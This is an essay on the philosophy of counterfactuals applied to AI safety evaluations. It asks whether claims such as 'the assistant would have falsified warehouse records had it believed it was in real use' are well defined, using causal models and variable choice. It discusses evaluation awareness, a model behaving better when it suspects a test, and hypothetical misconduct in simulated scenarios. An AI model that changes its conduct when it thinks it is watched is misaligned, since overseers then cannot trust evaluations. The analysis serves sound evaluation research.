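# Variable choice and the ambiguity of counterfactual claims about AI behaviour

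## What a counterfactual claim about a model leaves open

A counterfactual claim is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Researchers make such claims about language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents: for example, that a model would have answered correctly had the user not hinted at a wrong answer, or that it would have behaved worse had it not noticed the test. Such a claim is definitely true or false only once somebody has made several choices that the claim leaves unstated. This holds even when a researcher can read and change every number inside the model.

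Suppose a laboratory sets up an assistant, built on a language model, to keep the temperature records of a frozen-food warehouse. The warehouse manager writes that an inspector is coming on Thursday and tells the assistant to change three failed readings to passes. The assistant refuses. The warehouse does not exist, and the laboratory wrote the manager's messages as a test. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, mentions that the situation might be a test. A researcher reads the transcript and says that the assistant would have falsified the records if it had believed it was in real use.

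Safety testing relies on claims of this form. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, depend on simulated scenarios being realistic enough that a model's behaviour in them indicates how it would behave in similar real situations. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so, weakens that inference. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of evaluation awareness roughly a hundred to a thousand times as often in traditional alignment evaluations as in ordinary user traffic.

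### How a language model produces text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer below, using weights that training has fixed. The numbers a network computes along the way are its activations. In symbols, with $x$ for the input and $f_l$ for the computation in layer $l$,

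$$a_0 = x, \qquad a_l = f_l(a_{l-1}), \qquad y = a_L,$$

where the final output $y$ gives a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The chain of thought comes out in the same way, so its early sentences become input for the later ones and for the answer.

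Randomness enters only when the model samples a token. Someone who has the weights, the input and a record of the sampled tokens can replay the warehouse conversation, apart from rounding differences between machines. They can also stop at any layer to inspect or overwrite activations, but none of these numbers is labelled "belief".

### Closest worlds

Most philosophers start from the account that Robert Stalnaker gave in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973. It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. In the usual version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds in which A holds. Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world. For example, an unstruck match would have lit if somebody had struck it, because the most similar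 worlds in which somebody strikes it still contain oxygen and a dry match.

This version assumes that there are closest A-worlds, rather than an endless series of ever closer ones. Lewis dropped this assumption and required only that some world with both A and C be closer than any world with A and without C. On his account, a claim whose A is impossible is true by default. Ties matter more here. If two A-worlds tie for closest and C holds in only one of them, then on Lewis's view "C would have happened" and "C would not have happened" are both false. Stalnaker's version assumes a single closest world, and the claim is indeterminate if nothing in the context singles that world out.

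Which possible world counts as closest depends on which similarities matter. Quine imagined Caesar in command during the Korean War. In a conversation about Caesar's ruthlessness, it sounds right to say he would have used the atom bomb, and in one about his weapons, that he would have used catapults. Even when the topic is settled, judging closeness by overall similarity gives bad answers. Kit Fine pointed out that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a war, although a world where a short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like ours. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the kinds of similarity. Avoiding large violations of natural law comes first, then keeping the longest possible stretch of perfect match with actual history, then avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing.

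Lewis's ranking does not settle which of two candidate worlds in the warehouse case is closer to ours. In one, the laboratory wrote a more convincing scenario, so history departs from ours days before the conversation. In the other, the scenario is the same word for word, but the activations change partway through the run. The second world matches ours for longer, which counts in its favour, but it needs activations that the network would never compute from that input, possibly thousands of them at once. The ranking has no rule for deciding whether that is a small violation or a large one. Lewis would not have been troubled, since he held that counterfactuals are vague in the same way that similarity is, but the vagueness is a problem for a researcher who wants to know whether to release the model.

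### Structural causal models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced similarity with mechanisms. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables with an equation for each, saying how its value depends on the others and on background factors. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, treats the phrase "had X been x" as an instruction to make a minimal change to the model: delete the equation for X, write the constant x in its place, and leave the other equations alone. This is an intervention. If $M_x$ is the altered model and $u$ the values of the background factors, then the value Y would have had is the value it takes in the altered model:

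$$Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u).$$

Fine's short circuit no longer causes trouble. Making Nixon press the button changes the equation for the button and does nothing to the wiring.

Usually nobody knows $u$ directly, and Pearl recovers it in a procedure of three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. A model with two equations is enough to show them at work. Let C be 1 if the warehouse scenario contains a giveaway, such as a company named Example Foods, and 0 otherwise. Let T be the model's confidence that it is under test, from 0 to 1. Let F be its leaning toward falsifying the records, which it acts on when F exceeds 0.5. Suppose that

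$$T = 0.5\,C + U_T, \qquad F = 0.6 - 0.5\,T + U_F,$$

where $U_T$ and $U_F$ stand for whatever else varies from one conversation to the next, and $U_F$ is zero on average. In the conversation that the researcher read, C = 1, T = 0.8 and F = 0.12, so the assistant refused.

- Abduction works back from the evidence to the background factors. Here $U_T = 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ and $U_F = 0.12 - 0.6 + 0.4 = -0.08$. Something in this conversation, perhaps the manager's tone, made the assistant slightly less inclined to falsify than usual.
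- Action strikes out the first equation and writes T = 0.1. The giveaway is still in the text, but T no longer responds to it.
- Prediction solves what remains: $F = 0.6 - 0.05 - 0.08 = 0.47$. The assistant still refuses, and the researcher's claim is false.

The first step decided the result, because if $U_F$ had been left at its average of zero, F would have been 0.55 and the assistant would have falsified the records.

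Pearl's method gives a definite answer to any question phrased in the model's variables. But somebody must first supply the variables and equations, and translate "believed it was in real use" into something like T = 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also notes a worry that it may be impossible to explain what a structural equation means without using counterfactuals again.

### The ladder of causation

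The two figures, 0.47 for this conversation and 0.55 for an average one, are answers to different kinds of question. Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association (what does seeing X indicate about Y?), intervention (what happens to Y if someone sets X?) and counterfactual (given what happened, what would Y have been if X had been different?).

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work out all three rungs for one imaginary drug. In their model, only patients with a natural resistance to a disease ever show a certain symptom, doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients who show it, and the drug helps resistant patients but harms the others. On the first rung the drug looks good, because 74% of patients who took it survive, against 32% of those who did not. On the second rung it does harm on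 average, because 25% would survive if everyone had to take it and 40% would if nobody could. The third rung concerns whether the drug would have saved the patients who went untreated and died, and it would have saved about 2% of them. No trial can measure that last number, because patients who have died untreated can't then be given the drug.

The warehouse claim sits on the third rung because it concerns one conversation that has already happened. A finding that the assistant falsifies more often in conversations where it voices no suspicion would be first-rung evidence. An experiment that lowered its suspicion in a random half of conversations would provide second-rung evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, complain that studies of the insides of language models often describe lower-rung evidence in higher-rung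 language.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the ladder because, he argues, the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, which blurs the line between the second and third rungs. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) raises a similar doubt with a different argument. Maudlin may be right about the concepts, but in practice the average case and the particular case can still differ, as 0.55 and 0.47 do.

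### A system with nothing hidden

Counterfactual claims should be easier to test on language models than on patients, because a laboratory can rerun a model as often as it likes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats the network as a structural causal model, with the wiring of its computation as the causal graph. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does the same for a small network and notes that the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example with a tiny network that computes a logical function. Given the input (0, 1), the network reaches hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94 and outputs −1.2, which means "false". Changing the first hidden value to 1.34 while keeping the same input changes the output to 0.48, which means "true".

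So the sentence "had that hidden value been 1.34, the network would have output 0.48" is a third-rung claim whose answer anyone can compute. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the mechanisms can read off any causal fact. The laboratory knows all the mechanisms of its assistant, so by that reasoning the researcher's claim should have an answer too.

A claim about what an assistant would have done if it had believed it was in real use may have several conflicting interpretations. A hidden value is a variable of the network, but "believes it is in real use" is a description people apply to the network, and there are rival accounts of what would make it true of a machine. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, observe that someone could write out an entire language model as one mathematical function and still be unable to explain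 why it behaved as it did in a given context. The belief may also not be a single thing. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which three things varied partly independently: detecting an evaluation, changing behaviour because of it, and having an internal representation of the difference that researchers can manipulate. It suggests that evaluation awareness is a collection of loosely related phenomena. To rerun the assistant "with the belief changed", researchers first have to specify which numbers to change, and to what.

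### Five open choices

The choice of **variables** comes first, because "real use" might mean one thing or two. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), which tested an Anthropic model and others in simulated environments, counted simulation awareness (believing the computer services are fake) separately from evaluation awareness (believing the exercise is a check on alignment), because the two distort results in opposite directions. The test overstates the danger if a model does things to services it thinks are fake that it would never do to real ones, and understates it if a model behaves better than usual because it thinks its alignment is being examined. The warehouse assistant could well believe both that the frozen food is real and that somebody is grading its conduct. A single variable T can't represent that combination. It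 also can't represent beliefs that change over time, and in the Mythos transcripts remarks that the services were real often appeared alongside remarks that they were simulated.

The claim also leaves open the **alternative value**. The researcher said what the assistant did not believe but was vague about what it should have believed instead. With T = 0.1, the worked example gave F = 0.47 and a refusal. With T = 0, meaning the assistant is certain that the use is real, it gives $0.6 - 0 - 0.08 = 0.52$, and the assistant falsifies the records. Perhaps neither value is right. Signs of evaluation awareness seldom appear in ordinary traffic, so a deployed model may usually not consider whether it is being tested, which differs from being certain that the use is real.

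Even when the value of a variable is agreed, **how to set it** remains open. The laboratory could remove the giveaway from the scenario, tell the model that it is in deployment, edit its activations, or train it further. Total cholesterol poses the same problem in medicine, because a treatment can lower it through either of two components with different effects on the heart. Telling the model is the easiest method, but it works poorly. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose standing instructions described a real deployment still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated, and models with no standing instructions gave a probability about as high or higher. Similarly, in the toy equations, removing the giveaway sets C to 0 but lowers T only to 0.3, and F is 0.37.

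A counterfactual claim that changes one thing also leaves open what stays fixed. The assistant had already written that the setup might be a test. If its confidence now drops, that sentence could stay in the chain of thought, where the model will read it again, or be removed. The random draws that picked each token could stay the same or change. Keeping the manager's request fixed raises a further problem, because the request may itself cause suspicion. The AI Security Institute's case study distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial environment, and notes that a high-stakes task may arouse suspicion in deployment too. If an order to falsify safety records makes the model suspect a test wherever it meets one, then a counterfactual that keeps the order but removes the suspicion describes a situation that would rarely occur in real use.

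Finally, the claim leaves open the **mapping to the network**. Even after choosing T, the value 0.1, and direct editing of activations, the researcher still needs a rule, called an alignment map, that specifies which activations, at which layers and tokens, correspond to a confidence of 0.1. Two such maps can give the same confidence reading for each recorded conversation but require different edits, and the assistant may behave differently after each edit.

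### When a claim is well defined

A counterfactual claim is well defined when every admissible way of filling in its open choices gives the same answer. Here $d$ denotes one way of filling in all five choices, and $D$ denotes the set of admissible ones. The claim about the warehouse is well defined if the assistant falsifies the records under every $d$ in $D$, which makes the claim true, or refuses under every $d$, which makes it false.

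Context has to settle which changes are "admissible", as it did in the Caesar example. A researcher who wants to predict conduct after release has little reason to admit an edit that puts the activations in a state no real conversation would produce. If the aim is instead to find out what caused the model's behaviour in a particular run, rewriting the scenario addresses a different question, because the assistant would then be answering a different message. When no purpose is given, the claim could refer to either kind of change.

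The definition doesn't require finding the one correct meaning of "believed". Suppose $D$ contains three fillings: T = 0, T = 0.1, and removal of the giveaway. In the conversation above, they give F values of 0.52, 0.47 and 0.37, so the answers differ and the claim is not well defined. In another conversation, C and T are again 1 and 0.8, but $U_F$ is 0.1. F is 0.30 and the assistant again refuses, but the three fillings give 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55, so it falsifies the records under all of them. The researcher's claim is therefore true of that conversation, even if the researcher had no particular filling in mind.

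A claim that is not well defined differs from one whose answer nobody knows. Philosophers draw a similar line in debates about everyday counterfactuals. "If I were in my office, I would breathe normally" sounds true, but quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that all the air would leave the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes three responses. Alan Hájek concludes that the sentence is false. H. Orri Stefánsson argues that the sentence may still be true, and that the chance threatens only our knowledge of it. Alexander Kocurek's view allows that most such sentences are unsettled, meaning that there is no fact to know.

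Both conditions can arise in the warehouse case. Suppose the researcher specifies exactly which activations to edit and how, but the laboratory has not yet run the edit. The claim is then well defined, and an afternoon of computing would supply the unknown answer. If the laboratory has instead run every admissible version of the edit and the results conflict, no further run could settle the claim, and the researcher has to say which version they meant.

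## How the choice of variables changes the answer

Two researchers can agree on every recorded fact about a conversation and on how the model works, yet disagree about what it would have done if it had been less suspicious, because they describe its suspicion with different variables.

### Three confidences, two answers

Suppose the warehouse assistant is unsure whether the conversation is a test of its conduct, a piece of fiction such as a role-playing game that nobody is grading, or real use. Its confidence is T = 0.6 for a test, F = 0.2 for fiction, and 0.2 for real use. F no longer stands for the leaning toward falsification, as it did earlier. The assistant's confidence that the situation is unreal is then U = T + F = 0.8.

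Suppose also that the assistant's misconduct M, the probability that it falsifies the records, equals F. The assistant behaves well when it suspects a grader or thinks the food is real, but it goes along with the plot when it thinks it is in a story. Whether actual models treat a game differently from a test is a question for experiments, and the example assumes only that they could.

One researcher describes the assistant with the variables T and F, gives each its own equation, and sets misconduct, M, equal to F. To find out what would have happened had T been 0.1, this researcher replaces the equation for T with T = 0.1 and leaves the equation for F unchanged. F stays at 0.2, so misconduct also stays at 0.2.

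A colleague describes the same assistant using the variables T and U. Since F is U − T, the colleague writes M = U − T. Setting T to 0.1 now leaves U at 0.8, so F and misconduct both rise to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

| | Actual conversation | T set to 0.1, F unchanged | T set to 0.1, U unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test (T) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fiction (F) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Unreal (U) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
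| Real use | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Misconduct (M) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

So the sentence "had its confidence in a test been 0.1, the assistant would have been more likely to falsify the records" is false if the variables are T and F, and true if they are T and U. Neither researcher has made a mistake, since U − T is F and both equations for M therefore fit every recorded conversation. They would also agree about any fully specified change. With T at 0.1 and F at 0.2, misconduct is 0.2, and with T at 0.1 and F at 0.7, it is 0.7. They disagree about which of those two states "had T been 0.1" refers to, because setting T means holding the other variable fixed, and that variable is F for one researcher and U for the other.

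*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) compares choosing variables to choosing a language, since nobody can add new events to a model as they go. With T and F, "T falls and U stays the same" is not an intervention on a single variable. The two models also imply different causal graphs, because T has no effect on M in one and a strong negative effect in the other. *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) counts two models as equivalent when they agree on all the "essential" causal information that their common variables can express. By that standard the two researchers' models are not equivalent, even though each can be translated into the other without loss.

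### Two particles that stay put

The philosopher Peter Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, worked out what such translations do to a causal model in general. The simplest case is a pair of particles on a line. Each stays where it is until somebody moves it, so with $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the positions,

$$P_1(t) := P_1(t-1), \qquad P_2(t) := P_2(t-1).$$

Across many such pairs the two starting positions vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Spirtes then describes the pair with two other variables:

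$$C = 2P_1 + P_2, \qquad D = P_1 + 2P_2.$$

Using C and D instead of $P_1$ and $P_2$ loses no information, because $P_1 = (2C - D)/3$ and $P_2 = (2D - C)/3$. The laws also keep their form, since C and D, like $P_1$ and $P_2$, stay the same until somebody interferes.

The translation does not preserve the idea of changing one variable. Suppose the particles are at 2 and 3, so that C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone changes both C and D, to 3 and 6. Conversely, starting again from 7 and 8, setting C to 4 while holding D at 8 moves both particles, to 0 and 4. Similarly, when the researcher who describes the assistant with T and U changes T while holding U fixed, F changes too.

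Spirtes takes seriously the view that $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the real variables and that C and D are a perverse way of talking about them. The particles are in different places, so pushing one is a local act. Changing C without changing D means moving both particles at the same instant by coordinated amounts, and no mechanism could do that reliably without a faster-than-light signal.

But Spirtes doubts that the reply helps outside physics. A prediction about a manipulation doesn't require that anyone carry it out deliberately, knowingly or reliably. People pass laws and prescribe drugs without knowing which variable they are manipulating. Many properties that scientists study also have no separate locations. For example, inflation and gross domestic product are both properties of one economy.

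Both points apply to the assistant. Its confidence that a scenario is a test and its confidence that the scenario is fiction are properties of one network, and perhaps of the same activations. A laboratory that deletes a sentence about grading from the scenario doesn't know beforehand whether the assistant will then treat it as real use or as a story.

Statistics might seem to offer a way to tell good variables from bad ones. Most methods for inferring causes from data depend on the causal Markov condition, which requires that, in a set of variables that leaves out no common causes, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. C and D violate this condition. Although $P_1$ and $P_2$ are independent, C and D each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, a correlation of 0.8. Neither causes the other, and they have no hidden common cause, because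 the positions are C and D under another description, not causes of them.

The test is weak for linear systems whose variables follow bell curves, one of the most common kinds of model. Spirtes points out that infinitely many redescriptions of such a system satisfy the condition. For example, the sum and the difference of the two positions are as independent of each other as the positions themselves, yet moving the first particle changes both.

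Redescription can also make a simple system complicated. Spirtes takes a system in which A affects B but B does not affect A, and applies the same formulas, with A and B in place of the positions. The resulting variables, C and D, affect each other in a loop. Programs that search data for causal structure run more slowly and report less when a system has loops or correlated errors, and Spirtes knew of none that was provably reliable when a system had both. The "wrong" variables (the quotation marks are Spirtes's) make causes harder to find, but they do not make any of the resulting statements false.

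### Green and grue

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result from Spirtes's examples to linear structural equation models in general, which are a standard tool in the social sciences. The matrix form shows why translation is so easy. If x is a list of variables, B the matrix of their effects on one another and e the background factors, the model is $x = Bx + e$. For any invertible matrix R, the redescription $y = Rx$ satisfies

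$$y = (RBR^{-1})\,y + Re,$$

which is again a linear model, generally with correlated background factors. The step from T and F to T and U is one of these redescriptions, with the rows of R equal to (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Eberhardt then explores how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help in choosing among the sets of variables. Interventions help less than one might hope. Suppose a laboratory lowers T to 0.1 by some method and misconduct stays at 0.2. The colleague who uses U can say that the method also lowered U, and so has no reason to give up that variable. The experiment shows what the method does to the assistant, and both researchers can describe that effect correctly.

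T and F give the simpler model in the example, because M then depends on one variable instead of two. But this result depends on which behaviour the researchers chose to study. If they had studied one that depended on the assistant's total confidence in unreality, such as careless handling of files, T and U would have given the simpler model.

The title refers to a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Call an object "grue" if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colours for the next one.

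Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words are taken as basic. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition combines two ordinary colours with a time. The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explain that Goodman answered this objection by introducing a partner word, "bleen", for objects that are blue and observed before now, or green and not observed before now. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to use a time to define "green", as grue if observed before now and bleen otherwise.

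The same symmetry makes it hard to decide between the two researchers by rejecting whichever variable is a compound. "Unreal" looks like a compound because it can be defined as "test or fiction", but someone who starts with "unreal" and "test" can define "fiction" as whatever is unreal and not a test. *The Problem of Logically Complex Causes* shows that variables built with "or" cause trouble for a leading definition of an intervention, and proposes to bring in causal powers, which are what things can do by their own nature. Applying this to a language model would require knowing which internal state has the power to produce misconduct, and rival mappings onto the network may identify different states.

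### Criteria for better variables

James Woodward, the philosopher who gave that definition, judges variables by how well they serve causal explanation and doesn't look for nature's own variables. His manipulability theory of causation starts from the idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as common sense, that if C causes E, then manipulating C in the right way should change E. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists the seven criteria for choosing variables that Woodward proposed in 2016. In the credence example, only the fourth and sixth could favour one pair of variables over the other, and applying them requires data from many conversations. The third counts against both pairs.

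1. Variables should be well-defined targets for intervention, with a clear answer about what would happen if somebody changed them. Both pairs pass, with different clear answers. T on its own fails, since nobody has said where the lost confidence goes. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* accordingly asks when a variable is suitable as a cause relative to a set of variables, and not in isolation.
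2. Changing a variable should have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest. Again both pairs pass and single variables can fail. If a researcher tracks only U, then raising it by way of T leaves misconduct alone and raising it by way of F increases misconduct.
3. It should be possible, in principle, to change each variable whatever values the others take. Confidences can't add up to more than 1, so T and F restrict each other, and T can't exceed U. In the actual conversation the restriction is even the same, because T can go no higher than 0.8 whether F stays at 0.2 or U stays at 0.8.
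4. The variables should satisfy the causal Markov condition. If T and F vary independently from one conversation to the next, then T and U are correlated, because U contains T, and the data favour T and F. If T and U vary independently, the data favour them instead. A correlation might also mean only that the same features of the scenario influence both confidences.
5. The causal relationships should be as close to deterministic as possible. M = F and M = U − T are both exact, so the two pairs tie.
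6. The relationships should be stable when background conditions change. The two equations for misconduct hold or fail together, being the same equation in different words. The equations for the confidences can come apart, however. Suppose that adding a remark about grading usually raises T and leaves F where it was. With T and F, one equation has to change to accommodate the remark; with T and U, two do. If such remarks usually turn suspicion of a story into suspicion of a test, the advantage goes to T and U.
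7. The graph should represent the causal dependencies accurately. Each graph is accurate about the interventions that its own variables describe. To say that one of them is more accurate, somebody would already have to know which interventions matter, which is what the two researchers disagree about.

The problem with the third criterion is easy to fix, but the fix gives another answer. Let Q be fiction's share of the confidence not assigned to "test", so that Q = F/(1 − T) = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. T and Q can vary independently between 0 and 1, except when T = 1. If T falls to 0.1 and Q stays at 0.5, fiction and misconduct each get half of the remaining 0.9, or 0.45. This is arguably the most natural of the three readings, because the assistant spreads the confidence it has withdrawn from "test" over the other possibilities in their old proportions.

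Still, the criterion doesn't establish that 0.45 is correct, because a researcher can rescale the other descriptions so that they meet it too. Replacing T with T/(1 − F) keeps F as a variable and still gives 0.2, and replacing T with T/U keeps U and still gives 0.7.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* mentions a related warning sign. If X and Y each seem able to affect the other, that counts against using a set of variables that contains both. Both original pairs show this sign near their limits, where a large enough rise in T would force F down or U up.

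Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues more broadly that the 2003 version of Woodward's theory has no effective constraints on variables. Defenders of the theory had said that it could justify the common feeling that psychology or economics sometimes explains an event better than the underlying physics does. Franklin-Hall replies that, depending on how one applies it, the theory either gives no preference to the higher-level explanation or recommends explanations that are too abstract. Woodward's 2016 criteria do add constraints, but they still allow at least three answers in the credence example.

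One alternative is to construct the variables from experiments. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) treats a high-level variable as a way of grouping detailed states. Two detailed states belong in the same group if imposing either of them leads to the same probabilities for the effects, and each group is one value of the cause. For the assistant, this method groups together all states with the same F, since they lead to the same misconduct. The cause of misconduct is therefore F, and neither T nor U is needed.

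This method improves on choosing variables by taste, because the two researchers learn that misconduct depends on how seriously the assistant takes the idea that it is in a story. But the original sentence was about T, and the method gives it no meaning beyond implying that the researcher should have asked about something else. If the researchers also cared about how often the assistant remarks that it is being tested, T would presumably reappear as a cause of those remarks.

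### Choosing what one can measure

Rice accepts Woodward's criteria for causal explanation but thinks them too narrow, because scientists also build models for many other purposes. They always have to work with the measurements, techniques and computing time available, a constraint Rice calls the "tyranny of availability". Rice argues that such modelling reasons should usually be the main justification for choosing variables. Rice puts them ahead of claims that the variables are natural or explain best, because scientists can only compare variables in those ways if somebody can build a working model with them.

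The main example is a 2011 model by Martha Garlick and colleagues of chronic wasting disease in mule deer. Deer move more slowly through good habitat than through bad, so one average rate of movement for the whole landscape would be misleading, and a model of every small patch would be too slow to run. Garlick's team averaged over blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres because the existing measurements came at that scale. They did not need to argue that a block of this size is a natural unit in the life of a deer. They used an averaging technique that had worked on similar problems in physics and ecology, and ignored seasons and sex differences so that it would apply. Simulating a year took 3.85 seconds instead of 45 hours.

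From cases like this Rice draws five rules of thumb, to be weighed together. Modellers should choose variables that

- the available techniques require,
- allow them to use techniques with a record of success on similar problems,
- let the model exchange information with models at other scales,
- they can compare with the available data, and
- need the least computation.

Rice's rules describe well how laboratories come to talk about evaluation awareness. Laboratories have the models' written reasoning and classifiers that sort it. A laboratory that counts remarks about a simulated environment and remarks about an evaluation, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5, has measurements closer to U and T than to F. Under Rice's rules, it would work with U and T, and the answer to the question about the assistant would be 0.7. If it had a classifier for role-play instead, it would work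 with F and T, and the answer would be 0.2. But what the assistant would have done surely doesn't depend on which classifier the laboratory had.

Rice warns against inferring, from a variable's place in a useful model, that it is a natural kind or a plausible target for intervention. The deer model did not need its variables to be such targets. Similarly, a count of remarks about evaluations may be a good variable for monitoring a model or forecasting its behaviour. But the claim that the assistant would have behaved differently at T = 0.1 is about an intervention, and a variable's availability can't justify that claim.

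One possible objection is that good reasons to think certain variables are real should always override convenience. Rice grants that a technique which succeeds in many fields must be tracking something in the world, such as which things depend on which, but it doesn't follow that each variable in the model stands for a real property. This seems right, and it applies fairly strongly to words like "suspicion", which people used for other things before they applied them to language models.

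### Relative to what?

If neither causal criteria nor modelling reasons settle the matter, perhaps nothing does. A relativist would say that the sentence about the assistant is true relative to T and U, false relative to T and F, and that there is nothing more to settle. Michael Strevens raised this possibility in 2007 as an objection to Woodward, whose definitions of causation mentioned a set of variables. According to the objection, whether one thing causes another should not depend on which variables someone chooses.

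Woodward answered in 2008 that only *direct* causation is relative in this way. On this view, X is a cause of Y, without qualification, if it is a cause of Y in at least one set of variables. T would then be a cause of misconduct, because T and U are such a set. But this counts too many things as causes unless something restricts the sets. Spirtes's two particles have nothing to do with each other, but we can describe them by the position of the first and the sum of both positions. In that description, moving the first particle while holding the sum fixed moves the second, so the position of the first counts as a cause of where the second will be. Woodward's answer also wouldn't help with the assistant, since we could know that T is a cause of misconduct in some set of variables without knowing what misconduct would have been at T = 0.1.

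A better reply is that the choice of variables affects only which state a short sentence picks out. The two researchers agree about what the assistant does in every state either can describe. Woodward's emphasis on ends is useful here, because a researcher with a definite purpose often has a reason to prefer one state. Someone who wants to know how the assistant treats genuine warehouse records needs the state where the withdrawn confidence goes to real use, and misconduct there is 0.2. Someone worried about users who disguise harmful requests as stories needs the state with F at 0.7. Once the purpose is clear, the level of misconduct in the relevant state, whether 0.2 or 0.7, is a fact about the assistant and not about the researcher.

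The relativist is therefore right about the researcher's original sentence. But counterfactuals that begin "Had T been 0.1 and F unchanged" or "Had T been 0.1 and U unchanged" each have the same truth value in both descriptions.

### Starting from states

Scott Garrabrant developed a formal framework that doesn't take the variables as given. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) observes that Pearl's methods for inferring causal order use a list of variables as well as statistics, and that the results depend heavily on the list. Similarly, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom can reason correctly from it and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

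Garrabrant starts instead with a finite set of possible states. A variable is any way of sorting the states into groups, and each group is a value of that variable. A set of variables is a factorization if every combination of their values picks out exactly one state. This turns Woodward's third criterion into an exact condition. If the assistant's confidences come in steps of a tenth, there are 121 ways to pair a value of T with a value of F, but only 66 of them add up to 1 or less. The other pairs match no possible state, so T and F are not a factorization, and neither are T and U.

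In an example from Spirtes, A and B are independent variables that are each 0 or 1, and C is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they differ. This gives four possible states. Garrabrant lists the four factorizations of a four-element set. One is trivial because it treats the whole state as a single variable, and the other three correspond to A with B, A with C, and B with C. Larger sets can have many more factorizations, with 1,681 for eight states and over four sextillion for twenty-four.

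Now suppose that A and B are both 0, and somebody asks what would have happened had C been 1. We can change C and keep the other factor fixed using what Garrabrant calls a "chimera function", which builds a state by taking some factors from one state and the rest from another. If the factors are A and C, then A stays at 0 and B becomes 1, whereas if they are B and C, then B stays at 0 and A becomes 1.

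Statistics can sometimes narrow the choice, because separate factors have to be independent. If A is 1 in 70% of cases and B in 60%, C is correlated with both, so only A and B can be the separate factors. If A and B are independent and each is 1 in half of cases, all three pairs are independent, and no amount of data on these variables will help choose between the pairs.

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, 2024) extends the approach to variables that are functions of other variables, such as the position of an object in an image, which depends on the pixels. With such variables, in general no causal graph satisfies both the causal Markov condition and its converse, faithfulness, which allows only the independences that the Markov condition implies. In a factored space model, T, F and U could all be functions of the same underlying states, so the two researchers could share one model. They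 would still need to agree on the factors before they could say what the assistant does when only T changes.

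## When one variable can be set in several ways

Two laboratories can set the same variable to the same value and still find different effects, because they changed different things to set it. An instruction to set a variable is an ambiguous intervention if people can carry it out in several ways that affect the outcome differently. The standard example is blood cholesterol, which is easier to discuss than suspicion because scientists know what it consists of.

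### Medium cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol is correlated with heart disease and therefore recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers don't know that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease while another, HDL, prevents it. Different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so trials of those diets give conflicting results.

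In the numerical version, HDL and LDL are each either low or high. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
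| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

Weighting each risk by its share of people gives the rate in the whole population:

$$0.48 \times 0.4 + 0.12 \times 0.1 + 0.32 \times 0.8 + 0.08 \times 0.3 = 0.484.$$

Setting somebody's total cholesterol to medium therefore gives a risk of 0.1 or 0.8, far below the population rate or far above it. Measuring the total more precisely would not resolve the ambiguity, since the total is the same in both cases. The other two values are unambiguous because only one combination makes the total low, with a risk of 0.4, and only one makes it high, with a risk of 0.3. So a claim about what would have happened had her cholesterol been high can be clear even though the same claim about medium cholesterol is ambiguous.

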